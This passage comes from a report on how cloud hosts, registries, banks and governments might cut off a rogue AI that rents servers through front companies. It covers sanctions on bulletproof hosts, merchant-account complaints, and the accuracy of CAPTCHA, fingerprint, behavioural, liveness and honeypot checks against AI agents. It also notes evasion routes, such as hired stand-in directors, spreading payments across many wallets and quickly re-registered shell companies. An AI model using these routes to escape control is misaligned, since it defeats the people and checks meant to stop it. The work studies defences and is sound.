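The address registry could have made the move harder. RIPE NCC (2026), the Dutch organisation that registers IP addresses for Europe and the Middle East, says it must enforce EU sanctions by freezing a listed holder's registration. The holder can keep using its addresses but can't transfer them or acquire more. The registry therefore couldn't freeze blocks that had left Stark before 20 May. Other blocks passed from PQ Hosting Plus to WorkTitans after that date, so the registry apparently didn't treat PQ Hosting Plus as sanctioned. Its July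 2026 list of restricted holders included none from the United Kingdom, Moldova or the Netherlands.

The Dutch tax and financial crime service, FIOD, acted almost exactly a year after the listing. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation*, it said that much of the sanctioned company's infrastructure had passed to a Dutch company around the time of the listing. FIOD believes that company was a front and that a second Dutch firm kept its servers online. It arrested the directors of both on suspicion of making economic resources available to sanctioned entities, according to Willkie's *Dutch authorities arrest two men suspected of violating Russia sanctions* (2026). NL Times' *Two arrested for facilitating pro-Russia cyberattacks, violating EU sanctions* (2026) also reports the arrests.

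KrebsOnSecurity (2026) identifies the second firm as MIRhosting. Its founder, Andrey Nesterenko, denies evading sanctions and says the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the sanctions appeared. The registry shows addresses moving after the sanctions, but his account could also be true, since addresses and machines can be transferred separately. The newspaper de Volkskrant found that WorkTitans and MIRhosting were the networks most used in attacks on Danish government bodies in November 2025, six months after the listing. MIRhosting says it saw no unusual traffic and had received no complaints.

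After the raid, THE.Hosting told customers that the data on their servers was lost for good. An AI whose only copy was on one of those servers would have lost that copy too. Dutch police could not reach the addresses that had gone to UFO Hosting in Russia.

### Aeza

Aeza, a host based in St Petersburg, had no known leak to warn it, but it moved almost as fast. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* announced sanctions on Aeza Group, three connected companies and four of its managers on 1 July 2025. Under US rules, the sanctions also cover any company in which listed persons together own at least half, so using a subsidiary does not avoid them, though using a company in somebody else's name may.

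Recorded Future (2025) found that Smart Digital Ideas, a Serbian company, appeared in the address registry within hours of the sanctions announcement, and that Aeza began transferring its American addresses to the Serbian company within a day. Hypercore, a British company, appeared on 3 July and received some of the addresses the next day. According to Silent Push, Hypercore's new network number dated from 10 July and already covered more than 2,100 addresses when Aeza's ranges began moving to it on 20 July.

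The United States and the United Kingdom sanctioned Hypercore on 19 November. The Record reports that the US measures also named Smart Digital Ideas and a company in Uzbekistan. Aeza had begun the change within a day, and governments took 141 days to respond to it.

Over the longer term, Aeza appears to have grown. Antipov (2026), in *Семь бед — один ребрендинг*, summarises a study by Qurium, a Swedish non-profit that investigates online disinformation. Aeza's main network had about 6,400 IP addresses at the end of 2022. By September 2026, Aeza International and a connected firm, NetCrafters, used more than 137,000, over two-thirds of which were held by eleven legal entities. The study doesn't show how much of the growth came after the sanctions, or how many of the addresses serve criminals.

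*From Darknet to Disinfo* (Vejnbender, 2025) reports that RIPE NCC has to follow EU sanctions but not American ones, and that the EU had still not listed Aeza in December 2025. The rule that freezes transfers therefore didn't apply while Aeza was making them. The lack of an EU listing also let European firms keep connecting Aeza to the internet. When Recorded Future checked in autumn 2025, about half of Aeza International's address blocks were connected through aurologic, a German provider.

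Aeza's two co-founders were already in custody when the sanctions came. Russian authorities had arrested them in April over a drug marketplace that used Aeza's servers. Even a host with Aeza's reputation can plead ignorance by pointing to a reseller. Aeza had told Vejnbender's outlet that the marketplace was a customer of one of its resellers and that it had not known.

### Media Land

On 19 November 2025 the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia also sanctioned Media Land, another Russian host. In the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025), a British police official predicted that this would make it harder for criminals to plan and profit from their schemes. The EU followed on 13 July 2026, according to InternetUA's *ЄС запровадив санкції проти низки росіян і компаній за кібератаки* (2026), so firms in the EU could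 still legally supply Media Land for nearly eight months after the first sanctions.

Alexander Volosovik, known as yalishanda, owns Media Land. Most of his customers' websites were still active in June 2026, seven months after the first sanctions. Intel 471 began counting too late to show how many customers left soon after those sanctions.

US prosecutors unsealed charges in July 2026 against three Russians and their hosting companies over attacks that cost victims more than $62 million (figure from Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*). The companies were Media Land and its sister firm ML.Cloud, and arrests are unlikely while the defendants stay in Russia (Сизов, 2026, *США звинувачують російських «куленепробивних» веб-хостерів у кібератаках*).

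Physical seizure affected Virtualine more directly. When officials seized its web domain in October 2026, the host also lost most of its servers, according to CNews' *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026). A host has to replace seized servers, whereas one that is only sanctioned can keep its servers and rename them.

### What the sanctions on hosts achieved

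The Dutch arrests are the clearest result of the sanctions, which made it a crime for firms in the EU to supply Stark. FIOD is investigating that crime. If the case succeeds, the listing will have worked a year late, through police action against companies it didn't name.

Sanctions also forced Stark and Aeza to find or form companies in several countries, transfer addresses and explain the changes to customers. Nobody has published an estimate of what this cost them. Registering a company is cheap, and Aeza's speed suggests that it was not much of an obstacle.

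Stark may have kept its addresses but lost some of its customers, which registry data wouldn't show. A reader who runs servers commented on KrebsOnSecurity's article that malicious traffic from Stark's network had fallen sharply and that most of it had moved to other hosts, not to Stark's successors. He thought the customers had become nervous. This is one anonymous person's reading of his own logs. The loss of customers would matter for isolation only if they had more trouble finding servers elsewhere, and in this account they had little.

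Hosts have also lost upstream suppliers, though the best-documented loss came before any sanctions. In July 2024, Qurium exposed Aeza's role in a Russian disinformation campaign, and the British provider DataCamp then ended its contract with Aeza. Qurium's *Disinformation, Malware and Drugs* reports that several providers cut off networks that its investigations had exposed. Aeza said in August 2024 that it had replaced DataCamp with aurologic, so the loss caused it little lasting trouble.

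### Banks that served counterfeiters

Spammers in 2010 faced the same kinds of countermeasures that bulletproof hosts face now. When defenders blocked the spammers' servers and web domains, the spammers replaced them. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for something harder to replace.

Researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months and traced them to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They then tried to buy from these shops with special payment cards, whose issuer could tell them which bank received the money. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 passed authorisation and 56 went through. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods that the spam advertised. That percentage is weighted by how heavily spam advertised each shop, not by how much the shop sold.

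A shop could register another domain within minutes and rent another server within a day. A new merchant account, which lets a business take card payments, needed approval from a bank and usually a payment processor, and could take days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues therefore suggested that the banks that issued customers' cards refuse certain payments to the few banks that served these shops.

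In practice, trademark owners complained about one merchant account at a time. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed the results through two years of test purchases. A complaint worked like this:

1. Somebody orders a counterfeit product with a payment card.
2. The record of the payment identifies the seller's bank.
3. The owner of the brand sends the evidence to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard.
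4. The network passes it to the bank, which can face a fine if it keeps the merchant.
5. The bank investigates and closes the account.

Closing an account generally took weeks at most, but merchants came back with new accounts, sometimes at another bank, and isolated complaints achieved little. Complaints worked better when a brand owner kept buying from a seller and reporting it until the seller ran short of banks. Several sellers of counterfeit software then gave up the brand or stopped trading. Visa was "burning us with napalm", according to a member of a forum for people who promoted such shops.

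Merchants adapted in other ways. Some dropped only the brands whose owners complained, which protected those owners but left the rest of the business running. Others looked for ways to be paid without cards. Some began to screen customers, asking for identity documents or rejecting orders that looked like tests. Screening lost them genuine sales. It also hid some accounts from the researchers, who could not always tell whether an account had closed or the shop had stopped selling to them.

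A bank that processed a large share of such sales for years must have had some reason to wonder about them, and may have been negligent or wilfully blind. The complaints worked whether or not the bank's ignorance was real, because they gave it specific evidence about one customer and it risked a fine if it then failed to act.

### Payments without a merchant's bank

Spam-advertised shops needed banks because their customers paid by card. A bulletproof host's customers are willing to pay in cryptocurrency, as MaxiDed's were after PayPal became difficult to use. Many now use stablecoins, tokens whose value an issuer ties to a currency such as the dollar. These payments involve no merchant's bank to complain to, but the issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze the tokens held at any address.

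The US Treasury sanctioned the Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex in 2022, but it kept operating for nearly three years. In March 2025 it announced that Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, had blocked wallets holding 2.5 billion roubles (about $28 million), and it suspended its services. The freeze quickly halted the exchange, which the sanctions had not done, but the business continued through Telegram-based services, and US officials say an exchange called Grinex is its successor, according to ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions new report unveils* (2025).

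RUSI's *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia’s War Machine* describes a similar shift in Russia's purchases of restricted goods. As banks checked payments more closely, buyers and their intermediaries moved to stablecoins, successor exchanges and informal brokers. Sanctions damaged parts of this system, but its users adapted.

Closing a merchant account stops future sales, whereas a freeze takes the money already in a wallet. An owner can create another wallet in seconds for free, so freezing works best against a large balance whose owner doesn't expect it. A rogue AI that paid its hosts weekly and spread its money over many wallets would lose little each time.

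An AI might still need somebody to exchange its cryptocurrency for ordinary money or accept it for goods. Aeza did, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that it used exchanges to cash out from a cryptocurrency address that had received over $350,000. Those exchanges may not have known whose money it was, which would put them in much the same position as the banks of 2010.

Merchant accounts also matter to an AI that sells a service to the public, because most buyers would expect to pay by card. Closing its account would reduce its income, and action against hosts would raise its costs. Either could stop it from covering its bills.

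### The two interventions compared

| | Sanctions on hosts | Complaints to banks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 141 days to sanction Aeza's new companies; 363 days from Stark's listing to the raid | Usually weeks at most from complaint to closure |
| Duration | Little or no interruption before police seized servers | Until the merchant found another account; longer if complaints continued |
| Cost to the enforcer | A legal case for each name, government approval and, for seizures, a police operation | A test purchase and a documented complaint for each account |
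| Displacement | New companies holding the same addresses; some customers may have changed host | New accounts, other brands and other ways to pay |

The hosts' displacement was unusual because only the legal owner changed, so most of Stark's and Aeza's customers didn't have to do anything. In the earlier model, an AI could keep going if willing suppliers replaced 5% of its lost capacity. In the registry data, Stark and Aeza preserved a far larger share.

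How long a replacement takes may explain most of the difference. If a business uses one account or company at a time, then:

share of time in operation = service life ÷ (service life + time to replace it)

If a bank closes a shop's account after two weeks and the shop needs three weeks to open another, the shop can take cards 40% of the time. Aeza's new companies had 141 days before governments listed them, and Aeza needed about a day to bring in the first, so it could operate more than 99% of the time. If governments had listed each new company within two weeks, Aeza would still have operated 93% of the time, so faster sanctions would have achieved little while replacement took a day. A merchant with several accounts at once would do better than this calculation suggests, which is why brand owners had to pursue every account.

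Screening customers at sign-up makes a replacement account slower to get, and detection afterwards shortens the life of each account. Complaints to banks had both effects, because they got merchant accounts closed when banks were already making new merchants wait.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. Neither intervention had a control group, so nobody knows what the hosts or merchants would have done if left alone. The markets also differ, because counterfeiters needed ordinary shoppers and an international card system, while Aeza could serve criminals from Russia. The outcomes are hard to compare too, since a failed purchase is direct evidence of a lost sale, but an address that still works is weak evidence of a host's profits.

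Recorded Future and Silent Push have a commercial interest in reporting that threats persist, because they sell services that track malicious networks. They are also more likely to write about a host that survives than about one that quietly closes. Academics with no such services to sell did the payment studies, but their results depended on which sellers brand owners chose to pursue.

Even with these doubts, the whole difference is hard to attribute to bias. The registry entries are public, and the Serbian company's record carries the date the United States announced its sanctions.

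### Frightening the firms in between

Defenders of sanctions can accept all of this and argue that a listing is mainly meant for the firms that supply the host. Aeza and Stark depended on data centres, connectivity providers, registries and banks, most of which have honest customers and much more to lose. If a listing frightens those firms into checking whom they serve, it closes gaps left by negligence, even though the host itself ignores it.

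Suppliers have legal grounds for this fear. The U.S. Department of the Treasury warns that it can impose civil penalties under strict liability, meaning that a firm can be penalized even if it didn't know it was dealing with a sanctioned party. Others who deal with that party risk being sanctioned themselves. A negligent supplier therefore gains nothing by staying ignorant, and even an unwitting one may be liable.

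RIPE NCC, a neutral firm under such pressure, checks its members and other address holders against the EU and US sanctions lists. By July 2026 these checks had produced 2,172 alerts. Only 25 were confirmed cases to which its sanctions duties applied, while 2,021, or 93%, were false, exempt or otherwise outside those duties. A holder can't acquire or transfer addresses until staff clear the alert. This is the same false-alarm problem as in the earlier model, though here it mostly delays honest members instead of expelling them.

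The registry also restricts anyone who fails to cooperate with its checks or can't produce the documents to settle the matter, even if they haven't been proven to be a front. Sixteen such holders account for about 97% of the IPv4 addresses on its restricted list. A cloud host could apply the same rule to Larkfield by refusing it more servers until Larkfield documented who controlled it.

Fear had less effect on aurologic. In June 2024, a year before the US sanctioned Aeza Group, journalists from the German outlet CORRECTIV showed aurologic's chief executive, Joseph Hofmann, a fake news article that led back to his network. He said that this proved nothing definite and that he would act only if the authorities formally contacted him, because removing every suspect customer would eventually leave him without sales. After the sanctions, he said that Aeza Group was not his contractual customer.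 Recorded Future found that aurologic still connected Aeza International, which was on the same US sanctions list.

From then on, aurologic could hardly have been unwitting about Aeza International. It rejects the accusation that it supports bulletproof hosting and says its staff follow the law. Recorded Future leaves open whether such firms are negligent or complicit, and notes that EU and German law generally don't require a provider to monitor customers unless it has actual knowledge of illegal use. An American sanctions listing carried little direct legal force in Germany. If Hofmann meant what he told the journalists, a formal notice from a German authority might have achieved more with far less effort.

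Such a notice would resemble the complaints that closed merchant accounts, and providers may be concentrated enough for it to work. Recorded Future identified more than a dozen abuse-heavy networks that used aurologic. Railnet, which carried several bulletproof brands including Virtualine, routed about 95% of its address blocks through aurologic, and another network routed all eleven of its blocks that way. Aurologic could have disrupted many hosts at once, much as three banks could have disrupted most spam-advertised shops. But Aeza quickly replaced DataCamp, which suggests that connectivity is easier to replace than a merchant account, so the next provider would need a notice too.

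MIRhosting paused its service to WorkTitans only after the newspaper report and the arrests, and described the pause as temporary. DataCamp acted on publicity alone. Publicity also seemed to matter more than the law in the experiment with sanctioned officials' names, and the firms that still replied were no stricter about identification. A frightened provider will turn away Aeza if it sees the name, but it has to check the customer to recognise Aeza behind a Serbian company that is a few hours old.

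Governments sometimes supply the information for such checks along with the threat. SecurityWeek reports that CISA and its partner agencies released their guidance on bulletproof hosts alongside the November 2025 sanctions on Media Land and Aeza's new companies. No study has measured how many providers followed the guidance, or whether the Dutch arrests have made others recheck their customers. The arrests are more likely than a sanctions listing to worry a firm like aurologic, because police can search the offices and seize the servers of a provider in Germany or the Netherlands.

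## Detecting an AI agent that poses as a human customer

A provider that fears sanctions can check its customers against a list of names, but a rogue AI may not be on any list. The AI still has to fill in forms, answer questions and run an account, which software tends to do differently from a person. A host might therefore notice that no human is operating Larkfield's account even though the company's papers are in order.

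Researchers have tested the main signals mostly on websites, in online surveys and in identity checks rather than at cloud hosts. A detector can miss an agent by classifying it as a person, or raise a false alarm by classifying a person as an agent. A host needs to know the rate of both errors, because refusing everybody would eliminate misses but also turn away every human customer.

### Puzzles

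A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people find easy and software finds hard, such as dragging a piece into a gap or clicking pictures in the right order. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), which used 20 types of puzzle, people succeeded 93.3% of the time and every AI agent did far worse. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74%, GPT-5.4 70% and the weakest model 9%. The two sets of puzzles differ, but a correct answer is now much weaker evidence that a customer is human than it was in 2025.

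Song and colleagues also checked how the model reached its answer. On eight types of puzzle, they accepted a correct answer only if the clicks and drags fitted a genuine attempt to solve it. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 24%, and Gemini scored highest at 45%. This greatly improves detection, though newer models may already do better. If a host allowed three independent tries, a model with a 45% success rate would still get through 83% of the time. The main results cover only models, so they don't show how many people the stricter rules would reject. Somebody with a tremor, for example, might solve the puzzle correctly but drag the piece in a way the rules don't expect.

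*Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate for a visual test in which people must find a hidden value. Of 182 British and American managers, 181 passed, in 10.7 seconds on average. One failure in 182 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, and blind customers could not take the test at all.

Many websites now score visitors in the background and show a puzzle only to suspicious ones. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents to test sites that used puzzles, background scoring and other defences, alone and in combination. Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, passed every defence when they ran Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. Combined defences stopped most of the others. All six agents passed a defence that makes the visitor's computer do a calculation,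 which is unsurprising because it tests computing power, not whether the visitor is human.

### Browser, device and network

A browser reveals details such as its version, the screen size, the installed fonts and the number of processor cores, which together form a fingerprint. Companies that run agents in the cloud often put them on identical machines, so the same unusual fingerprint keeps appearing. An agent on somebody's own computer uses that person's browser, so it is much harder to distinguish from its owner.

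In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a website built for the experiment. They recorded 1,000 runs by each agent and 546 by the students, then trained a program to attribute each run to a human or to a particular agent. Using browser fingerprints alone, the program had an F1 score of 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both misses and false alarms lower the score. In most of its errors, it mistook one agent for another. However, the students used their own computers, so their fingerprints were very unlikely to match those of agents on the researchers' machines. Wang and colleagues warn that such matches may occur in practice.

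A host can also check the reputation of a visitor's network address, meaning whether it belongs to a data centre or has a history of abuse. Fayolle and colleagues found this check weak on its own. A program given only the address and its network correctly identified the tool behind 60% of visits, compared with 99.3% when it was also given the browser fingerprint and technical details of the encrypted connection. Agents running on a user's own computer shared that user's address, and for two of the cloud services a reputation database flagged only 1–2% of visits as coming from a data centre. Simple scripts without AI got past Cloudflare's free bot protection, apparently because they came from a university network with a good reputation.

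The 99.3% comes from a narrow test, in which the researchers themselves made the human visits on two laptops. It shows that the program could tell a small set of known tools apart, but not how it would treat 100,000 customers with different machines. The "stealth" modes that some agents offer often made them easier to detect, because the altered details contradicted each other. Fayolle and colleagues still expect agents and defences to keep adapting to one another.

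Cloud hosts would find it especially hard to screen customers by network reputation. Many of their honest customers are engineers who may well connect from rented machines, so blocking data-centre addresses would turn away some of the people most likely to need servers.

### Typing, scrolling and pointer movement

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the students moved the pointer continuously and typed at an uneven pace. The agents' pointers jumped straight to their targets, and their text appeared all at once or faster than any person could type. The program's F1 score rose to 0.999 with these behavioural signals, and it made no mistakes on the test runs when it combined them with browser fingerprints. It reached its best performance after about a minute of activity with both kinds of signal, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone.

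The program's F1 score fell on a task that was not in its training data, to between 0.63 and 0.80 with behaviour alone and to between 0.93 and 0.97 with both. A host could avoid much of this problem by training a detector on its own sign-up form, until it changed the form. The perfect score may also overstate the program's accuracy, because each student did every task three times. Unless the researchers kept all of a student's runs in either the training data or the test data, the program was tested on students whose other runs it had been trained on.

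Detectors that predate AI agents usually sort visitors into people and bots, and an agent fits neither category well. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three of the detectors classified 30% to 39% of the sessions as human, while the fourth caught them all. With "agent" added as a third category, all three types of detector tested caught every agent. They never labelled a person as an agent, but they labelled 0.7% to 1.5% of people as ordinary bots.

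The people in that study were solving CAPTCHAs while the agent did other tasks, so a detector might have learned to recognise the task instead of the visitor. Choudhary and colleagues removed the measurements that could reveal the task, and detection stayed perfect. But they tested only one company's model with one automation tool, and they traced the signal to how that tool reports clicks and movements rather than to the model's reasoning. Redesigning the tool could therefore weaken the signal even if nobody meant to deceive a website. Wang and colleagues likewise expect the gap to narrow as agents behave more like people.

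### What the customer writes

Survey researchers have the same problem as a host, because they pay people they never meet. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents that each completed a survey 40 times while posing as people, and compared them with 3,242 human participants. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors in the background, caught two of the agents on every run and missed three on every run. Cloudflare's check caught none. Logging attempts to paste text exposed two agents on every run and never exposed the other seven. An invisible checkbox, which only software should tick, caught the agent in 59% of runs.

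Agents differed most from people in their free-text answers. These differences are between the average agent and the average person, so they don't show how reliably a host could judge one customer from one answer. Three of the agents ran on a desktop computer for only the cost of electricity, and their text was the easiest to tell from human text, while the fully commercial agents wrote more like people.

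| Study | Agents tested | Human sample | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all signals | 7, with 1,000 runs each | 56 students, 546 runs | All, on familiar tasks | None |
| Choudhary and colleagues, two categories | Claude, 1,025 sessions | Recorded CAPTCHA sessions | 61% to 100% | — |
| Choudhary and colleagues, three categories | Claude, 1,025 sessions | 3,000 recorded CAPTCHA sessions | All | 0.7% to 1.5%, as ordinary bots |
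| Fayolle and colleagues, all signals | 6, plus simpler tools | Researchers on two laptops | 99.3% of visits matched to the right tool or to a human | Almost none |
| Rilla and colleagues, reCAPTCHA v3 | 9, with 40 runs each | 3,242 survey participants | 34% | — |

If a host asked Larkfield to explain in its own words why it needs eight servers, an AI-written answer wouldn't prove that the customer was an AI, because many honest founders would also get an AI to write it. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on a large crowdsourcing platform had used language models for open-ended questions. Asking the customer whether it is an AI doesn't work well either. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found browser agents inconsistent about identifying themselves, and only one of Rilla and colleagues' nine agents regularly admitted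 to using AI, in 40% of its runs.

### Documents and faces

A rogue AI has no passport or face, so to pass a remote identity check it must forge them or hire someone who has them. The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products for these checks in 2025, and the results varied widely between products.

Document checks did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one of seven products met the target for rejecting fraudulent documents and another met the target for accepting genuine ones, but none met both. Matching a selfie to the photograph on a document worked better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that five of 16 vendors met every goal in a test with 1,632 volunteers.

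A liveness test checks that the camera is looking at a living person rather than a printout, a screen or a mask. Active tests ask the person to do something, such as turn their head, while passive tests only analyse the image. The best of 18 systems accepted none of the attacks (Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*), but results varied widely (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*). In an earlier round of testing, four systems stopped every attack and one had an error rate of 88% on screens and printouts (Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*).

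A host that buys an identity check may therefore get excellent protection or almost none, and it may not know which. The department published the document results without the vendors' names. Some of the vendors that did well have since identified themselves, but those that did badly have no reason to. A host that bought a weak product in good faith might count as unwitting, but it would let in many of the same customers as a negligent one.

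Printouts and screens are also old-fashioned attacks compared with synthetic video. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes recording how the phone moves during a selfie, as further evidence that a real camera took the picture. The paper sets its threshold to reject 1% of genuine users and measures how many attacks get through. According to the paper, a system with a low error rate at the threshold where it wrongly rejects users and wrongly accepts attacks equally often can still accept many attacks at the 1% threshold. A host should therefore decide what share of genuine users it can tolerate rejecting, and ask the vendor what share of attacks gets through at that setting.

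Software that looks directly for synthetic video performed poorly two years ago. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), which used fakes that had circulated online, one open-source detector missed half of the fake videos and flagged 31% of the real ones. Forged documents also remain hard to detect, and four leading forgery detectors had difficulty with the images in *FantasyID* (2025). Human reviewers aren't reliable either. Participants in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) accepted 26.68% of manipulated clips as genuine when asked whether the speaker was a particular named person. A host's staff would have even less basis for judging, because they have never seen Larkfield's director.

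Larkfield's hired director should still pass all these tests, so better ones would raise the AI's costs without revealing it.

### Decoys and patterns among accounts

After sign-up, a host can watch what the customer does. One technique is the decoy server, or honeypot, which has no legitimate users, so anybody who explores it is suspect. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up such servers with instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary script would not, then used reply speed to rule out people. In about three months they recorded 8.13 million break-in attempts and identified eight possible AI agents. The count left out any agent that ignored the instructions, and it predates the agents of 2026.

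Newer decoys can identify an agent from what it writes, without tricking it in this way. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built services that hand over fake credentials only after the visitor has written something, such as a record of the change it wants to make. Models write these records differently, and the system used the writing, along with the model's name where the agent gave one, to pick the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of cases. A separate test identified which of four candidates was the software around the model in 92% of runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the writing still helped to identify them. Agents can sometimes recognise a decoy, but *Honeyval* (2026) found that decoys run by language models largely fooled them and usually kept them busy for longer than a simple scripted decoy.

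Decoys that a host places inside its own network might catch an AI that looks for other customers' secrets, as the Railway engineer's agents reportedly did at Primcloud. Honest customers have little reason to open a decoy, so false alarms should be rare. But a rogue AI that only ran its own model on the servers it had rented would never touch one.

If investigators knew which model had escaped, a host could look for accounts that seem to run it. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, identified 14 models from their clicks and timing on websites, with F1 scores of up to 96%. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the same model ran in different agent software, and the method was only modestly better than chance at detecting a model it had not been trained on. Correctly identifying the model would still leave the host with a long list of accounts to check if thousands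 of honest customers used the same one.

Comparing accounts with one another may be more useful, and might have exposed Funnull's accounts at Amazon sooner. A host could look for documents, payment sources or wording that recur across supposedly unrelated companies. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* gives some indirect support for this, since its detectors found signs of AI use in patterns across all of a respondent's answers as well as in single answers. Nobody seems to have measured how well comparing accounts would work against an AI that opens many cloud accounts.

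### When honest customers use agents too

All the signals so far are meant to detect software. That made sense while nearly all automated sign-ups were abusive, but people now use agents for ordinary errands. Fayolle and colleagues give the example of booking a train ticket, and note that some websites may want to allow such agents. If 20,000 of a host's 100,000 customers were honest people who had an agent open their account, a perfect detector of agents would flag all of them along with one rogue AI.

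Checking whether a human is at the keyboard would also miss a rogue AI that had paid somebody to sign up. The host needs to know whether a person controls the account and is responsible for it.

| | Somebody controls the account and answers for it | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| A person signs up | Ordinary customer | Hired stand-in for a rogue AI |
| An agent signs up | Customer who delegates the task | Rogue AI acting for itself |

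Bot detection sorts customers by the rows of this table, but isolation depends on sorting them by column. JertLinc's agent, which announced that it was an AI and named its user, belonged in the left column. Larkfield belongs in the right column even though its director is human.

Detecting an agent is still useful if it prompts the host to ask who is responsible. The host could let the agent finish the form and then require a named person to confirm the order, explain its purpose and show that they can stop the servers. A well-briefed stand-in might pass this check, but an AI with nobody to send would fail. Signed agent identities could make honest customers' agents easier to detect, although agents don't have to use them.

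### Who is wrongly refused

False alarms affect some honest customers more than others. Somebody who controls a computer by keyboard or voice may hardly move the pointer, and very little pointer movement was one of the strongest signs of an agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Their human sample consisted of undergraduates, so the experiment's perfect score is weak evidence of how accurately such users would be classified. Some disabled customers may also rely on an agent to fill in the form, and a host that refused all agents would exclude them however accurate its detector was.

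*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that hidden traps can also exclude legitimate participants, because they can misfire when a page doesn't display as its designer intended. A screen reader, which reads a page aloud, might announce a checkbox that the designer had hidden only from sight. The invisible checkbox was the hardest check for Rilla and colleagues' agents to pass, but a host that adopted it for that reason could mistake blind customers for AI agents.

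Face checks can work less well for some groups. *BabelFake* (2026) compared detectors of synthetic video across sexes and ethnicities by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video. Most gaps were below four percentage points. The largest was 6.4, for a detector that scored 81.1 on white subjects and 74.7 on others. A lower AUC means more misses, more false alarms or both, depending on where the host sets its threshold, so these figures don't show how many more people the host would refuse. In the Department of Homeland Security's earlier liveness test, error rates also varied significantly with the type of smartphone.

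People without an accepted document always fail the document check. The department's document test used genuine documents from Maryland and California, so it is weak evidence of how the products would treat a founder with a passport from a country they rarely process. A host could offer such customers another route, such as a video interview or a small account with a deposit. But if that route is easier to pass than the document check, the AI will use it too, and it becomes the firm's weakest check. A low limit on what such accounts can rent would reduce that risk without excluding anyone.

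### At sign-up or during use

Sign-up may be too short for some of these signals, since a customer can finish a form before a behavioural detector has collected the one to three minutes of activity it needs. Automatic refusal is also hard on people wrongly flagged, who may never learn why they failed or whom to ask.

Monitoring during service gives the host more time, and it covers stolen accounts and accounts opened before the host had a detector. The host can also respond to a doubtful signal by asking a question instead of refusing service, so an honest customer who triggers a false alarm only has to answer a phone call. But signs of automation mean even less at this stage, because cloud customers routinely manage their servers with programs, so the host has to look for signs that the responsible person has disappeared or never existed.

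Repeating the identity check is one way to do that. If a check caught a synthetic face only half the time and its mistakes were independent, three monthly checks would still miss one impostor in eight. In practice the mistakes would be less independent, because a forgery that passes once will often pass again. A real person hired as a director would pass every time, but the AI would have to keep paying him and he would have to keep turning up. Larkfield's director stopped joining calls after sign-up, so the initial check could not have revealed his absence, but a monthly call would have done so within weeks.

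## Agent authentication and signed identities for AI customers

Agent authentication lets honest agents prove who they are, so a host can concentrate its checks on everybody else. This is the reverse of bot detection, which looks for software that hides what it is. An agent's proof is a digital signature, which the owner makes with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine.

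Several large companies now use a protocol called Web Bot Auth to authenticate AI agents. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, adopted it as a working draft on 1 September 2026. The protocol builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a 2024 standard for signing the requests that browsers and other programs send to websites.

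### One signed request

Suppose an honest company called Fernhill runs agents that open cloud accounts for small businesses. Under the draft by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a request from one of its agents to a host would work like this:

1. Fernhill creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory, a file at a fixed location on its own web domain.
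3. The agent writes its request and chooses which parts to sign. These include at least the host's domain and the address of Fernhill's directory. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key.
4. The agent signs these parts and attaches three extra lines to the request: the signature, a list of what it covers, and the directory's address.
5. The host fetches the directory, or uses a saved copy, and finds the key that matches the fingerprint. If somebody altered a signed part or used a different key, the check fails.
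6. The host decides whether to serve the agent, limit it, ask for more information or refuse.

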